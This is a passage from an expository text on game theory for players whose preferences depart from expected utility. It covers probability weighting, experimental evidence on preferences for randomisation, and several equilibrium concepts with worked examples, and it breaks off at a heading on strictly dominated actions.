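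If Row sees herself as moving first, her coin lands before Column chooses. Both actions are worth 1 to her, so the mix is also worth 1. If she sees herself as moving second, Column chooses before her coin lands. With w(p) = p², she values the coin at 1.5 if he has played Left (3 or 1 with equal chances) and at 0.25 if he has played Right (1 or 0). He plays Left with probability 0.577, so the mix is worth 0.667 to her.

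| How the player values an even mix | Matching pennies, w = p² | Safe or Risky, w = p² | Safe or Risky, w = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one lottery | 0.25 | 0.789 | 1.217 |
| In two stages, moving first | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| In two stages, moving second | 0.25 | 0.667 | 1.276 |
| Averaging her own coin within each move of the opponent | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Either action alone | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the player's coin flip helps in matching pennies but makes no difference in Safe or Risky. In matching pennies, heads and tails do best against opposite moves, so each hedges the other. In Safe or Risky, Risky does better against Left and Safe gives the same payoff against both moves, so mixing them provides no hedge.

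Dekel and colleagues prove that every finite two-player game has a Nash equilibrium if both players see themselves as moving first. Any mix of equally good actions is then as good as each action alone, a property Nash's proof relies on, and no player wants to change her action after randomising. The standard existence proof requires the set of best mixes to be convex, meaning that averaging two best mixes gives another best mix. For players who see themselves as moving second, the set is convex in every game only if they have expected-utility preferences.

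The paper by Dekel and colleagues also gives a game without an equilibrium. One player, who sees herself as moving second, judges each lottery by the average of its worst half, while her opponent cares only about expected value. As the opponent's mix changes, her best reply jumps from using one of her actions at least three-quarters of the time to never using it. But the opponent is willing to mix only if she uses that action exactly half the time. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether every departure from expected utility means that some game has no equilibrium.

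Crawford keeps the single-lottery calculation and drops the requirement that players themselves randomise, which leads to his equilibrium in beliefs.

### Do people like to mix?

Early experiments found both a preference for randomising and an aversion to it. In an experiment reported by Crawford, Clyde Coombs and Lily Huang asked subjects to rank two lotteries and a mixture of the two. Of the rankings, 45% were inconsistent with preferences linear in the probabilities. Among these, 59% put the mixture first, which fits strictly quasiconcave preferences, and 41% put it last. Three studies in the 1980s also found roughly equal numbers of violations in each direction.

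Crawford also discusses David Kreps and Evan Porteus's theoretical argument for expecting quasiconvexity. People often have to make other plans before they learn how a gamble turns out. Someone who knows which of two gambles she holds can fit her plans to it, while someone who holds a mixture needs one plan for both. People will therefore appear to dislike mixtures even if they follow expected utility.

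Camerer and Ho, in *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994), found widespread violations of betweenness and ruled out intransitive preferences as the cause. The violations were less systematic when subjects saw the mixture as a lottery over lotteries instead of a single lottery. Both presentations give the same final probabilities, so subjects were not just multiplying the probabilities of the two stages, and the difference between one-stage and two-stage evaluation matters for real choices. Camerer and Ho also fitted data from nine studies and found that three theories, each with one more parameter than expected utility, fitted much better. Two of these weight probabilities, one separately and one cumulatively, and the third, Gul's, satisfies betweenness.

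In a more recent experiment, reported in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) had 80 students choose between the same pairs of lotteries several times and paid them for one randomly chosen answer. A student who answers A, A and B to three identical questions has in effect chosen A with probability two-thirds. When the repetitions were far apart and unannounced, 90% of the students changed at least one answer. When students knew they would get the same question three times in a row, 71% still did. They almost never varied their answers when one lottery was clearly better. At least once, 29% paid a small fee to have a simulated coin decide. Varying answers was correlated with making the Allais choices but generally not with risk aversion.

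The usual weighting functions have trouble explaining these results. In one question, the first lottery paid 77 tokens with probability 1/4 and otherwise 38, and the second paid 94 or 16 with equal chances. A player with Tversky and Kahneman's function at γ = 0.61 and linear utility values the lotteries at 49.3 and 48.8, and an even mix at only 47.4. Mixes that put one-third or two-thirds on the first lottery are also worth less to this player than either lottery alone. Yet 48% of the students varied their answers when asked this question three times in a row. A convex w does even worse, because it rules out any strict preference for mixing, as Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) point out in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*. In rank-dependent utility, anyone who dislikes every mean-preserving spread has a convex w, and so cannot strictly prefer to mix.

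Their overview gives figures from several other experiments:

- Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker found that 28% of subjects chose differently in two repetitions of a question and 53% handed a decision to a free coin flip.
- Paul Feldman and John Rehbeck let subjects choose any mixture of two lotteries. About 95% mixed at least once, in roughly 45% of all choices.
- Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl offered a gamble with known odds, one with unknown odds and an even chance of either, and about half the subjects took the even chance.

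In early results also mentioned in the overview, the same people liked mixing gains and disliked mixing losses. Cumulative prospect theory allows this reversal because it applies the weighting function for losses to the probability of losing at least a given amount. If that function is concave, mixtures of losses become less attractive. Phade and Anantharam give a game in which turning every gain into an equal loss reverses the player's attitude to mixing.

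Agranov, Healy and Nielsen tested both games and lotteries in *Stable Randomization*. Each of their 84 subjects made every choice 20 times at once, with one choice randomly selected for payment, and 52% mixed in all four types of task while 17% never mixed. In one task, subjects played matching pennies against 20 past players and were told that 11 or 16 of them had played Left. The best strategy was to play the side that wins against Left every time, and any mix lowered the chance of the higher prize. Between 64% and 76% of subjects mixed at least once in each type of task, including those where mixing gave a dominated lottery. No weighting function can account for dominated mixing, because every increasing w respects dominance. When other subjects made the 20 choices one at a time and learned after each whether it counted, dominated mixing between lotteries fell by more than 20 percentage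 points, to about 40%. Mixing between a risky lottery and a sure amount did not fall. Some people seem to mix by mistake and stop when they consider each choice separately, but this does not explain all the mixing.

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's design in *Beyond Noise*, with new lotteries and 109 students in Rome. Answers varied in 27.1% of hard decisions and 20.4% of easy ones when the repetitions were consecutive, and in 38.4% and 34.3% when they were spaced. This confirms that people vary their answers across announced repetitions, but not that they do so only when the choice is hard.

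People may vary their answers without liking mixtures. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) tests for this difference by having 900 online participants build their preferred mixtures of two lotteries, then offering them one of the original lotteries against their own mixture. Someone who built the mixture because she liked it best should now put all the weight on it, while someone with a wavering preference for one lottery should lean the same way again. In the main treatment, 14.8% of the genuine mixtures fitted the first pattern and 75.7% the second. Random answers would have fitted the first pattern 18.2% of the time and the second 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the simulation method. The second pattern is therefore easy to satisfy, but the first occurred less often than it would by chance, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread taste for mixing.

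Noise also does not easily explain the earlier evidence. A person whose utility function varies from moment to moment but who follows expected utility at each moment would never pay for a coin flip, and Agranov and Ortoleva's students answered identical questions one right after another. Most of those who varied their answers in the announced repetitions also said they did so on purpose, often to hedge. If Adeney's explanation holds for games, a model should treat varied play as error around a preferred action, with better actions chosen more often, and should not give players a concave w to explain why they mix.

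## Equilibrium concepts and when they exist

In a Nash equilibrium of expected-utility players, it doesn't matter whether a strategy means a definite action or a mix of actions the player commits to, but it does matter when w is nonlinear. Game theorists have defined three equilibrium concepts for players with a nonlinear w, and these can lead to different predictions for the same game.

### Definitions

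In a mixed-action equilibrium, each player takes a single action that the others don't know. They share a belief about her action, and it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest effective payoff for her, given her beliefs about them. Keskin defined this concept in *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences* and proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium. In his formula, the value of a mix is the average of the effective payoffs of its actions, so mixing itself never benefits or hurts a player.

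In a committed-mixing equilibrium, each player chooses a mix and a device carries it out. The other players know the mix but not which action the device will select. Each player values her mix as a single lottery that combines the device's probabilities with those of the other players, and no other mix is worth more to her. Crawford calls this a Nash equilibrium, and Phade and Anantharam call it a black-box strategy Nash equilibrium.

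In an equilibrium in beliefs, players can also commit to mixes, but a player's opponents need not know which of her best mixes she has chosen. They give positive probability only to her best mixes, where a definite action counts as a mix. Crawford relaxed Nash's definition in this way because he found it counterintuitive that a player should have to be uncertain about her own decision just because the others are.

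The names of these equilibrium concepts are easy to confuse. Phade and Anantharam's "mixed black-box strategy Nash equilibrium" satisfies the same condition as Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs: the probabilities others assign to a player's actions are an average of the mixes that are best for her to commit to. Their "mixed action Nash equilibrium" is Keskin's concept. In both Keskin's and Crawford's concepts, the probabilities describe what the other players believe, but the equilibria can differ because Keskin's players choose among actions and Crawford's choose among all mixes.

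| Concept | What a player chooses | What the others believe | Exists in every finite game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | An action | They know the action | No |
| Mixed-action equilibrium | An action | Any probabilities over her best actions | Yes |
| Committed-mixing equilibrium | A mix | They know the mix | No |
| Equilibrium in beliefs | A mix | Any probabilities over her best mixes | Yes |

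### Safe or Risky under each definition

Column's payoffs in Safe or Risky are all 0 or 1, so for any strictly increasing w he maximises his chance of winning. That chance is (1 − p)q + p(1 − q), where p is the overall probability of Risky and q is the probability of Left. This expression is linear in q, so under all three definitions he plays both actions only if p is 1/2. Row's attitude to mixing then determines q.

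If Row has w(p) = p², she is indifferent between Safe and Risky when q is 0.577. This gives the mixed-action equilibrium, in which Column thinks Row's two actions are equally likely. There is no committed-mixing equilibrium, because Row never randomises and the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. There is an equilibrium in beliefs, because at q = 0.577 Row's only optimal strategies are the two pure actions, and Column's belief can give each of them probability 1/2.

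If Row has w(p) = √p, her best mix for q up to 1/3 plays Risky with probability 4q/((1 − q)(1 + 3q)). Column needs this probability to be 1/2, so 3q² + 6q − 1 = 0 and q = 2/√3 − 1, or about 0.155. Since Row has only one best mix, Column's belief must match it, so the committed-mixing equilibrium is also the equilibrium in beliefs.

| Row's weighting function | Mixed-action | Committed mixing | In beliefs |
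|---|---|---|---|
| p² (averse) | 0.577 | none | 0.577 |
| p (neutral) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| √p (seeking) | 0.111 | 0.155 | 0.155 |

The entries are the equilibrium probabilities of Left. The value 0.155 cannot be a mixed-action equilibrium for the risk-seeking Row, since Risky alone is then worth 1.18 to her and Safe only 1, so without a device she would always play Risky. With a device, she values the even mix at 1.32 and uses it. Conversely, 0.111 cannot be an equilibrium when Row has a device, since she would play Risky only 37.5% of the time and Column would respond by always playing Left. The device benefits her even after Column has adjusted, raising her equilibrium value from 1 to 1.32 and her average money from 0.67 to 0.73.

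### Games without a committed-mixing equilibrium

Crawford used a small zero-sum game to prove that an equilibrium may not exist. Column pays Row a if both players choose their first action, b if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise, where a and b are positive. Both players prefer a lottery to any lottery it dominates.

If one player chooses a pure action, the other has a single best reply, which is also pure because any mix would add a chance of a worse result. In equilibrium, then, either both players mix or neither does. Row wants the actions to match and Column wants them to differ, so no pair of pure actions is an equilibrium, and both players would have to mix. But a player with strictly quasiconvex preferences, such as a dual-theory player with a strictly convex w, won't mix two different lotteries even when she likes them equally. One such player is enough to rule out an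 equilibrium whenever a and b differ.

Suppose a is 2, b is 1 and both players have w(p) = p². In the equilibrium in beliefs, Row's first action has probability 0.268 and Column's has probability 0.414, while both probabilities would be 1/3 for expected-value players. Row values each of her actions at 0.343, but she values taking the first with probability 0.268 and the second otherwise at 0.304. She would therefore rather choose either action outright than let a device choose with those odds, although Column can still believe that Row is 26.8% likely to take her first action.

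If a equals b, an equilibrium does exist. When both players mix evenly, each wins with probability 1/2 whatever the other does, so neither can change the lottery and a dislike of mixing has no effect. Crawford calls it "somewhat startling" that an equilibrium exists here and in none of the neighbouring games. He found in von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on zero-sum games that a game has an equilibrium of this kind exactly when each payoff appears equally often in every row and in every column. Such games are extremely rare, so matching pennies gives a misleading impression of what happens when players dislike mixing.

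The same obstacle arises outside the theory of risk. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) studies players who receive several kinds of payoff, average each kind, and apply a utility function to the averages. An equilibrium exists if the utility functions are continuous and quasiconcave. It may not exist if they are strictly quasiconvex, because a mix is then worse than the best single action unless the actions it combines have equal expected payoffs of every kind.

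An equilibrium can fail to exist even when no player dislikes all mixing. Phade and Anantharam show this with a player who values money linearly and weights probabilities by Prelec's inverse-S function with α = 0.5.

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 |
| **B** | 3 | 1 |

The opponent maximises expected value and gets 1 for playing Right against A or Left against B, and 0 otherwise. If he plays Right less than 34.0% of the time, the player's best committed mix is A alone. If he plays Right more often than that, her best mix plays B at least 99.6% of the time. At exactly 34.0%, she likes both equally. She keeps a small chance of A in the second mix because it gives her a 0.26% chance of winning 4, which has a decision weight of about 8.7% under her w. The opponent is willing to mix only if she plays A half the time, and none of her best mixes is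 close to that. In the equilibrium in beliefs, he plays Right 34.0% of the time and thinks it about equally likely that she has chosen A alone or the mix that is almost all B. In the mixed-action equilibrium, he plays Right 38.1% of the time, which makes A alone and B alone equally good for her.

### Which step of the existence proof fails

Existence proofs for such equilibria usually rest on a fixed-point theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani. It concerns a rule that assigns a subset of a closed, bounded, convex set to every point of that set. Some point belongs to its own subset if the rule meets these conditions:

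- No subset is empty.
- Every subset is convex, so it contains all averages of its points.
- The rule has a closed graph. If xₙ converges to x, and yₙ belongs to the subset of xₙ and converges to y, then y belongs to the subset of x.

In a game, a point is a list of mixed strategies, one for each player. Each point is assigned the subset of all points that are best responses to it, and a point that belongs to its own subset is an equilibrium.

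Mixed-action equilibrium meets every condition for existence. A player with finitely many actions always has a best one. Her best responses are the mixes of her best actions, so they form a convex set. When w is continuous, effective payoffs change continuously with the other players' mixes, so an action that is best along a convergent sequence of those mixes is also best at the limit. The best-response graph is therefore closed. Metzger and Rieger give a short proof along these lines, which works because the value of a player's mix is linear in her own probabilities.

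With committed mixing, the only existence condition that fails is convexity of the best-response set. At q = 0.577, the risk-averse Row's best mixes are p = 0 and p = 1, but their average, a fair coin, is worth only 0.789 to her. As q passes this point, her best response jumps from 0 to 1 and skips the value of 1/2 that Column needs.

Equilibrium in beliefs restores convexity, because the others' belief about a player can be any average of her best mixes. For the averse Row at q = 0.577, this gives the whole interval from 0 to 1 instead of only its two endpoints. The graph also stays closed. Suppose the opponents' mixes converge, and so do the corresponding averages of the player's best mixes. If she has k actions, each average can be written using at most k best mixes. Along a subsequence, these mixes and their weights converge. By continuity, the limits of the mixes are also best, so the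 limit of the averages is an average of best mixes. Kakutani's theorem then gives an equilibrium.

Crawford reached the same result by altering the players' preferences. For each level of value, he takes the set of a player's mixes that reach at least that level and adds all averages of mixes in the set. He calls the game with these enlarged sets the convexified version of the original. Suppose q is 1/2 and Row has w(p) = p². The value of her mix falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.667 at p = 2/3, then rises to 0.75 at p = 1. In the convexified game, it falls to 0.75 at p = 1/3 and stays there, so the best mix is still p = 0. When q is 0.577, the convexified value is 1 for every mix, so Row is willing to play Risky half the time. Crawford proved that a game's equilibria in beliefs are exactly the Nash equilibria of its convexified version, and these exist by a standard theorem of Gérard Debreu's.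 His proof needs only continuous preferences, so it also covers theories of choice without a weighting function.

An equilibrium may not exist if w is discontinuous. Suppose an optimistic Row player has w(0) = 0 and w(p) = 0.4 + 0.6p for every positive p. She values Risky at more than 1.2 if Left has positive probability and at 0 otherwise. She is never indifferent between Risky and Safe, so the game Safe or Risky has no equilibrium, even in mixed actions.

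### How the concepts overlap

Phade and Anantharam proved that every pure equilibrium satisfies all the definitions, and that every committed-mixing equilibrium is also an equilibrium in beliefs. They gave a two-by-two game for each remaining combination, so no other inclusion holds in general. Most of the combinations occur in Safe or Risky.

| Strategies and beliefs | Mixed-action | Committed mixing | In beliefs |
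|---|---|---|---|
| Averse Row, Left at 0.577 | yes | no | yes |
| Seeking Row, Left at 0.111, Risky at 0.5 | yes | no | no |
| Seeking Row, Left at 0.155, Risky at 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| Seeking Row, Left at 0.111, Risky at 0.375, if Column wins 5/3 instead of 1 against Risky | yes | yes | yes |
| The game with A and B, Right at 0.340 | no | no | yes |

In the fourth case, Column is indifferent when Row plays Risky 37.5% of the time. This is also Row's best mix when she likes both actions equally, a coincidence that requires finely tuned payoffs.

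The shape of w determines which equilibrium concepts coincide. If every player's w is convex, nobody gains from using a randomizing device, so equilibrium in beliefs reduces to mixed-action equilibrium. If every player's w is concave, an average of best mixes is itself a best mix, so equilibrium in beliefs reduces to committed-mixing equilibrium, which then always exists. Equilibrium in beliefs can differ from both only when some players have an inverse-S-shaped w or when risk-averse players face risk-seeking ones.

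The shape also affects how an equilibrium responds to payoff changes. Under expected utility, a small change in one of Row's payoffs changes only Column's probabilities. Crawford showed that this still holds when players strictly dislike mixing, because each player's probabilities still depend only on the other's indifference. When both players strictly like mixing, a change in Row's payoff generally changes her own probabilities too, and the probabilities can move in a different direction than expected utility implies.

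We can infer little about the players' preferences from a single equilibrium. Crawford proved that a Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium if we replace each player's preferences with their linear approximation at that point. For the risk-seeking Row in the committed-mixing equilibrium, the approximation is an expected-utility player who values a payoff of 3 at 6.46 times a payoff of 1. An observer who sees only this game cannot distinguish that player from the risk-seeking Row.

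### Solutions that are sets

Because an equilibrium may not exist, Ritzberger (1996), in *On Games under Expected Utility with Rank Dependent Probabilities*, considers solutions that are sets of strategies rather than single points. He proposes "fixed sets under the best reply correspondence", which contain exactly the best replies to their own members.

A fixed set exists even when players dislike mixing. We can find one by starting with all combinations of committed mixes, keeping only those that are best replies to some combination in the set, and repeating this with the smaller set. The sets shrink but never become empty, and their intersection is a fixed set. The argument uses continuity but not convexity, which fails for committed mixing. In Safe or Risky with the averse Row, the first round removes all of Row's mixes except Safe and Risky. Column then has no reason to mix either, so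 the second round leaves the four pairs of definite actions. Each of these pairs is a best reply to another, so the process stops.

Ritzberger found that set-valued solutions are robust to small departures from expected utility. Committed-mixing equilibrium lacks this robustness, since the game Safe or Risky has no such equilibrium when Row has w(p) = p^1.01, which is almost expected value.

One argument for sets is that players in a Nash equilibrium have no doubt about each other's strategies, so it is a poor model of people who are really uncertain what the others will do. But a set can be a weak prediction. In Safe or Risky, the set contains all four pairs of actions, so no single observation could contradict it, whereas the equilibrium in beliefs gives Left a probability of 57.7%.

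### Correlated equilibrium

In the concepts so far, players choose independently. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player her action. The distribution is an equilibrium if every player wants to follow her recommendation. In Keskin's version, a player first works out how likely the others' actions are given what she has been told, then applies w to those probabilities.

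In the stag hunt, adding a mediator does not change the thresholds. A hunter with w(p) = p² follows a recommendation to hunt stag only if it makes her at least 82% sure that her partner has received the same one.

Under expected utility, the conditions for following recommendations are linear in the mediator's probabilities, so the correlated equilibria form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. The Nash equilibria lie on its boundary. In their paper on the geometry of these equilibria, Phade and Anantharam show that the correlated equilibria still form a convex polytope in two-by-two games when the players' reference points are fixed. A player's belief is then a single number, and w only moves the threshold at which she switches actions. In games like Safe or Risky, the polytope is a single point, the mixed-action equilibrium, so a mediator cannot help. If both players want to match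 and neither action is weakly dominated, the polytope has five corners, including the two pure equilibria and the mixed one.

With three actions, the set of correlated equilibria can split into separate pieces. In Phade and Anantharam's example, one player values money linearly and weights probabilities with Prelec's function, with α = 0.5.

| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 69 | 61 | 20 |
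| **Center** | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| **Bottom** | 101 | 41 | 0 |

Suppose the mediator recommends Top and the player then thinks Red has a 40% chance. Her effective payoffs depend on how the remaining 60% is divided between Yellow and Green.

| Chance of Yellow | Top | Center | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.81 | 37.68 | 38.78 |
| 5% | 39.85 | 39.96 | 39.81 |
| 10% | 40.90 | 40.89 | 40.87 |

She follows the recommendation when the chance of Yellow is 0% or 10%, but not when it is 5%. Yellow gives Center its best payoff, and w magnifies a small chance of that payoff. The example has two correlated equilibria, one on each side of this gap, with no path of correlated equilibria between them. Mixed-action equilibria still always lie on the boundary of the set of correlated equilibria, as they do under expected utility, except in trivial games where no player's action affects her own payoff.

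The gap also explains why the revelation principle fails. Under expected utility, this principle means that a mediator needs to send only a recommended action. Suppose a mediator sends the player one of two equally likely messages. After one, she thinks Yellow has no chance, and after the other, she thinks it has a 10% chance, with Red at 40% in both cases. She plays Top after either message. If the mediator replaces both messages with the recommendation "Top", she thinks Yellow has a 5% chance and plays Center.

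Phade and Anantharam found that this matters for learning. Suppose players forecast each other's actions in every round, and their forecasts are calibrated, so that an action forecast at 10% occurs in about 10% of the rounds with that forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had shown that, for expected-utility players, the frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria. For players who weight probabilities, the frequencies converge to the larger set of equilibria that a mediator can reach with arbitrary messages. A player may choose Top in some rounds because she forecasts Yellow at zero and in others because she forecasts it at 10%. When the two kinds of round are pooled, Top can look like a mistake even though it was her best choice given each forecast.

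### Commitment, one-off play and populations

Committed-mixing equilibrium requires a device that the player cannot overrule and opponents who know how she has set it. A tax authority that publishes its audit rate and lets a computer select the returns comes close. In most other situations, opponents see only the player's actions. An equilibrium in beliefs also gives players access to a binding device, but they use it only when they prefer to. Crawford offers this as an answer to the common objection that businessmen don't randomise. Mixed-action equilibrium needs no device.

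People who play a game only once have no record from which to learn the right probabilities, so their beliefs must come from what they know about each other. Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out what expected-utility players need to know for their beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) extends their result to a large class of other preferences. In a two-player game, if Column knows what Row believes about him and knows that she is rational, then every action he thinks she might take must be a best response to her belief. The same holds with the roles reversed. The argument doesn't require players to average utilities, but each must know the other's belief, which is a demanding condition. In Safe or Risky, Column has to know that Row gives Left a probability of 57.7%, and strangers who meet once would have trouble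 working that out.

The probabilities are easier to interpret if many people play Row's part, each takes a definite action, and Column meets one of them at random. The probability of Risky is then the share of people who choose it, and anyone in Column's position can learn it from experience. Mixed-action equilibrium fits this case if the people in Row's part have no binding device, or if they are risk-averse and so would not use one. For a risk-seeking population, the equilibrium chance of Left is 0.111 without devices and 0.155 with them, so the modeller has to decide whether people can commit.

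The simplest model of learning in this setting is fictitious play, in which each player treats the past frequencies of the opponent's actions as probabilities and picks the best action. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (2026) analyses the convergence of fictitious play in games with two actions, for preferences that include rank-dependent utility. It studies an "actionwise" equilibrium, in which players evaluate each action separately. In Safe or Risky, the risk-averse Row switches actions at the same probability of Left as an expected-utility player with square-root utility. Known results for two-by-two games therefore apply to her, and the frequency of Left tends to 0.577.

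Learning over many rounds raises a difficulty if the same person plays every round and collects the total. At a 40% chance of Left, a player with w(p) = p² values one play of Risky at 0.48, less than the sure 1 from Safe. But if she applies w to her total from 100 rounds, she values always playing Risky at about 112 and always playing Safe at 100. Gains and losses largely cancel out over the 100 rounds, so she behaves almost like a risk-neutral player. The equilibrium at 0.577 therefore describes people who play once, are paid for only one round, or judge each round separately.

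## Gains, losses and dominated strategies

So far, players have compared every payoff with zero, so no payoff has been a loss. But a player who expected 3 may experience a payoff of 1 as a loss of 2. Cumulative prospect theory allows for this by giving each player a reference point and treating payoffs above it differently from those below it.

### How the theory values an action

A player in this theory has three characteristics besides her beliefs.

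- Her reference point r divides the payoffs. Amounts of at least r are gains, and smaller amounts are losses.
- Her value function v gives each amount a value, with v(r) = 0. It increases everywhere, and it is steeper for losses than for gains, a property known as loss aversion. It usually flattens with distance from r in both directions.
- She has two weighting functions, w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses.

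She weights gains from the top, as before, using w⁺. She weights losses from the bottom, so a loss's decision weight is the increase in w⁻ when its probability is added to that of all worse payoffs. The action's value is then

```
V = ∫ w⁺(chance of a gain worth more than t) dt
  − ∫ w⁻(chance of a loss worse than t) dt     (t from 0 upwards)
```

where v measures how much each gain or loss is worth.

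Tversky and Kahneman's median subject valued a gain of x at about x^0.88 and a loss of x at about −2.25x^0.88. Suppose Row values gains and losses this way, with the median weighting exponents of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses and a reference point of 1. If Column is equally likely to play Left or Right, Safe pays Row her reference point, so it is worth 0. Risky gives her a gain of 2, worth 1.84, or a loss of 1, worth −2.25. The gain has weight 0.421 and the loss 0.454, so Risky is worth 0.774 − 1.021, or about −0.25. She plays Safe, although Risky pays 1.5 on average and Safe pays 1.

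The two weights sum to 0.875. If the payoffs are all gains or all losses, the weights come from a single weighting function and sum to 1. If the lottery has both gains and losses, the gains' weights sum to w⁺ of the chance of a gain and the losses' weights to w⁻ of the chance of a loss, and these two numbers need not sum to 1. They do so in every lottery only if w⁻(p) = 1 − w⁺(1 − p), in which case the theory reduces to rank-dependent utility with a kinked utility function. A total below 1 is not a problem as long as v(r) = 0, because the missing weight could be assigned to the reference point without changing V.

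### Moving the reference point

The same player can be risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses. Suppose Row values money linearly, counts losses double and has w⁺(p) = w⁻(p) = p². An even chance of gaining 3 is worth 0.75 to her, less than a sure gain of 1.5. An even chance of losing 3 is worth −1.5 to her, more than a sure loss of 1.5, which is worth −3. The convex function reduces the weight of the best payoff for gains, where she cumulates probabilities from the best payoff down, and the weight of the worst payoff for losses, where she cumulates them from the worst payoff up.

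Her reference point therefore affects the equilibrium of Safe or Risky, even though the money payoffs stay the same. The table gives the chance of Left in the mixed-action equilibrium for this player and for one with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters.

| Reference point | Safe | Risky | Left, w = p² and losses double | Left, median parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | gain of 1 | gain of 3 or nothing | 0.577 | 0.420 |
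| 1 | nothing | gain of 2 or loss of 1 | 0.500 | 0.604 |
| 3 | loss of 2 | nothing or loss of 3 | 0.184 | 0.167 |

If Row's reference point is 3, Row is indifferent when 3(1 − q)² = 2. Row still plays Risky half the time in every case, whatever Column's reference point. Row earns 1.37 on average with a reference point of 0 and 0.78 with a reference point of 3.

Loss aversion matters only in the middle row, where the reference point is 1 and only Risky can bring a loss. This is why the player with the median parameters needs the highest chance of Left there. With a reference point of 0 she cannot lose, and with a reference point of 3 both actions bring only losses, so doubling them does not change her choice. An experimenter who gives subjects 3 in advance and then takes money away may thus see different play from one who starts them at 0 and pays them the same final amounts.

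Like a weighting function, a fixed reference point leaves the pure equilibria of a game without chance moves unchanged but can affect which one people reach. In the stag hunt, where stag pays 3 or 0 and hare pays 2, the hunter with w = p² had to be 82% sure that her partner would hunt stag. If she also counts losses double, she still needs to be 82% sure with a reference point of 0, but only 67% with a reference point of 2, and 42% with a reference point of 3, because hare is then a certain loss. *Reference dependence, cooperation, and coordination in games* shows that reference dependence can help purely self-interested players coordinate more generally in single-shot games, without communication or salient labels.

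### Reference points that depend on play

The reference point r can instead be what a player expects to get, with the expectation correct in equilibrium. *Loss Aversion Equilibrium* (Shalev, 1997) builds a solution concept on this idea, using probabilities without a weighting function. A payoff x counts as x if it is at least r, and as x − λ(r − x) if it is below r, where λ measures loss aversion. With λ = 1, each unit of loss counts double.

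A reference point r is consistent with a lottery if the lottery's value, measured from r, equals r. In matching pennies, where a player wins 1 or 0 with equal probability, this means r = 1/2 − λr/2, so r = 1/(2 + λ). Every lottery has exactly one consistent reference point, because its value never rises as r rises and so equals r at only one point.

In a loss-aversion equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response given her reference point r, and r is consistent with the resulting play. Shalev proved that such an equilibrium always exists by applying Kakutani's theorem to strategies and reference points together. The step that fails for committed mixing works here because, with r held fixed, the value of a mixed strategy is the probability-weighted average of the values of its actions.

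In simultaneous games, it makes no difference whether a player foresees that switching strategy would also change her expectations. Suppose a deviation has a consistent reference point r′ above her present r. It is worth r′ when measured from r′ and at least as much when measured from the lower r, so it was already profitable with r held fixed. The converse holds for the same reason.

In Safe or Risky, Row's reference point r is 1 for every λ. She mixes, so both actions must be worth r to her, and Safe is worth r only if r = 1. If q is the chance of Left, Risky is then worth 3q − λ(1 − q), which equals 1 when q = (1 + λ)/(3 + λ). The chance of Left therefore rises from 1/3 without loss aversion to 1/2 at λ = 1.

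Becoming more loss-averse can help or hurt a player. In matching pennies it lowers her own value and does not change her opponent's. Shalev also gives a three-player game in which it helps the first player. When her loss-aversion parameter λ rises from 1 to 2, the second player must play one of his actions 38.6% of the time instead of 37.2% to keep her indifferent. This lowers the value of the third player's gamble from 0.457 to 0.443, so the third player switches to a sure payoff of 0.45. The switch doubles the first player's possible payoffs, and her value rises from 0.457 to 0.693.

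Keskin added probability weighting in *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences*. Each player's reference point is a function of everybody's mixed strategies, and Metzger and Rieger describe it as roughly the value the player gets from those strategies. The player judges all her actions against this same point. Keskin used one weighting function for both gains and losses, but Phade and Anantharam note that his existence proof also works with a separate function for each. If the reference point is the sure amount Row finds as good as her own equilibrium play, both her actions must be worth zero, so the reference point is again 1 and the middle row of the earlier table applies.

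The existence proof needs the reference point to change continuously with the players' strategies. Metzger and Rieger show why with a single player who chooses between payoffs of 1 and 2. Her reference point is 1 if she might take the 1, and 2 if she is certain to take the 2. She values a gain at its square root and a loss at minus twice its square root. If she takes the 1 with a small probability p, her value is 1 − p, because the 2 counts as a gain of 1. If she is certain to take the 2, it equals her reference point and is worth 0. (Metzger and Rieger put this value at −2, but their formula gives 0 and the conclusion is the same.) Her value rises as p shrinks but drops to 0 when p is zero, so she has no best choice.

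The example depends on the player taking into account how her choice changes her reference point. If she holds the reference point at 2 while comparing her options, the 2 is worth 0 and the 1 is worth −2, so taking the 2 for certain is an equilibrium. Even when players hold the reference point fixed in this way, a jump in it can rule out equilibrium, but only if there is a risky option. Suppose Row has w = p² and doubled losses, and faces a fixed 40% chance of Left. Her reference point is 3 if she is sure to play Safe, since she then thinks of the prize she gave up, and 0 otherwise. At 3 she prefers Risky, and at 0 she prefers Safe, so neither a definite action nor a mix is stable. If the reference point instead falls linearly from 3 to 0 as her chance of playing Risky rises from 0 to 1, in equilibrium she plays Risky about 55% of the time, with a reference point of about 1.36.

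*On Loss Aversion in Bimatrix Games* (Driesen, Perea and Peters, 2010) compares three rules for setting reference points, the first of which is Shalev's. Under the second rule, the reference point depends on which actions the opponent might play but not on how likely each one is. The reference point then jumps when the probability of an action falls to zero, and an equilibrium may not exist.

### Strictly dominated actions

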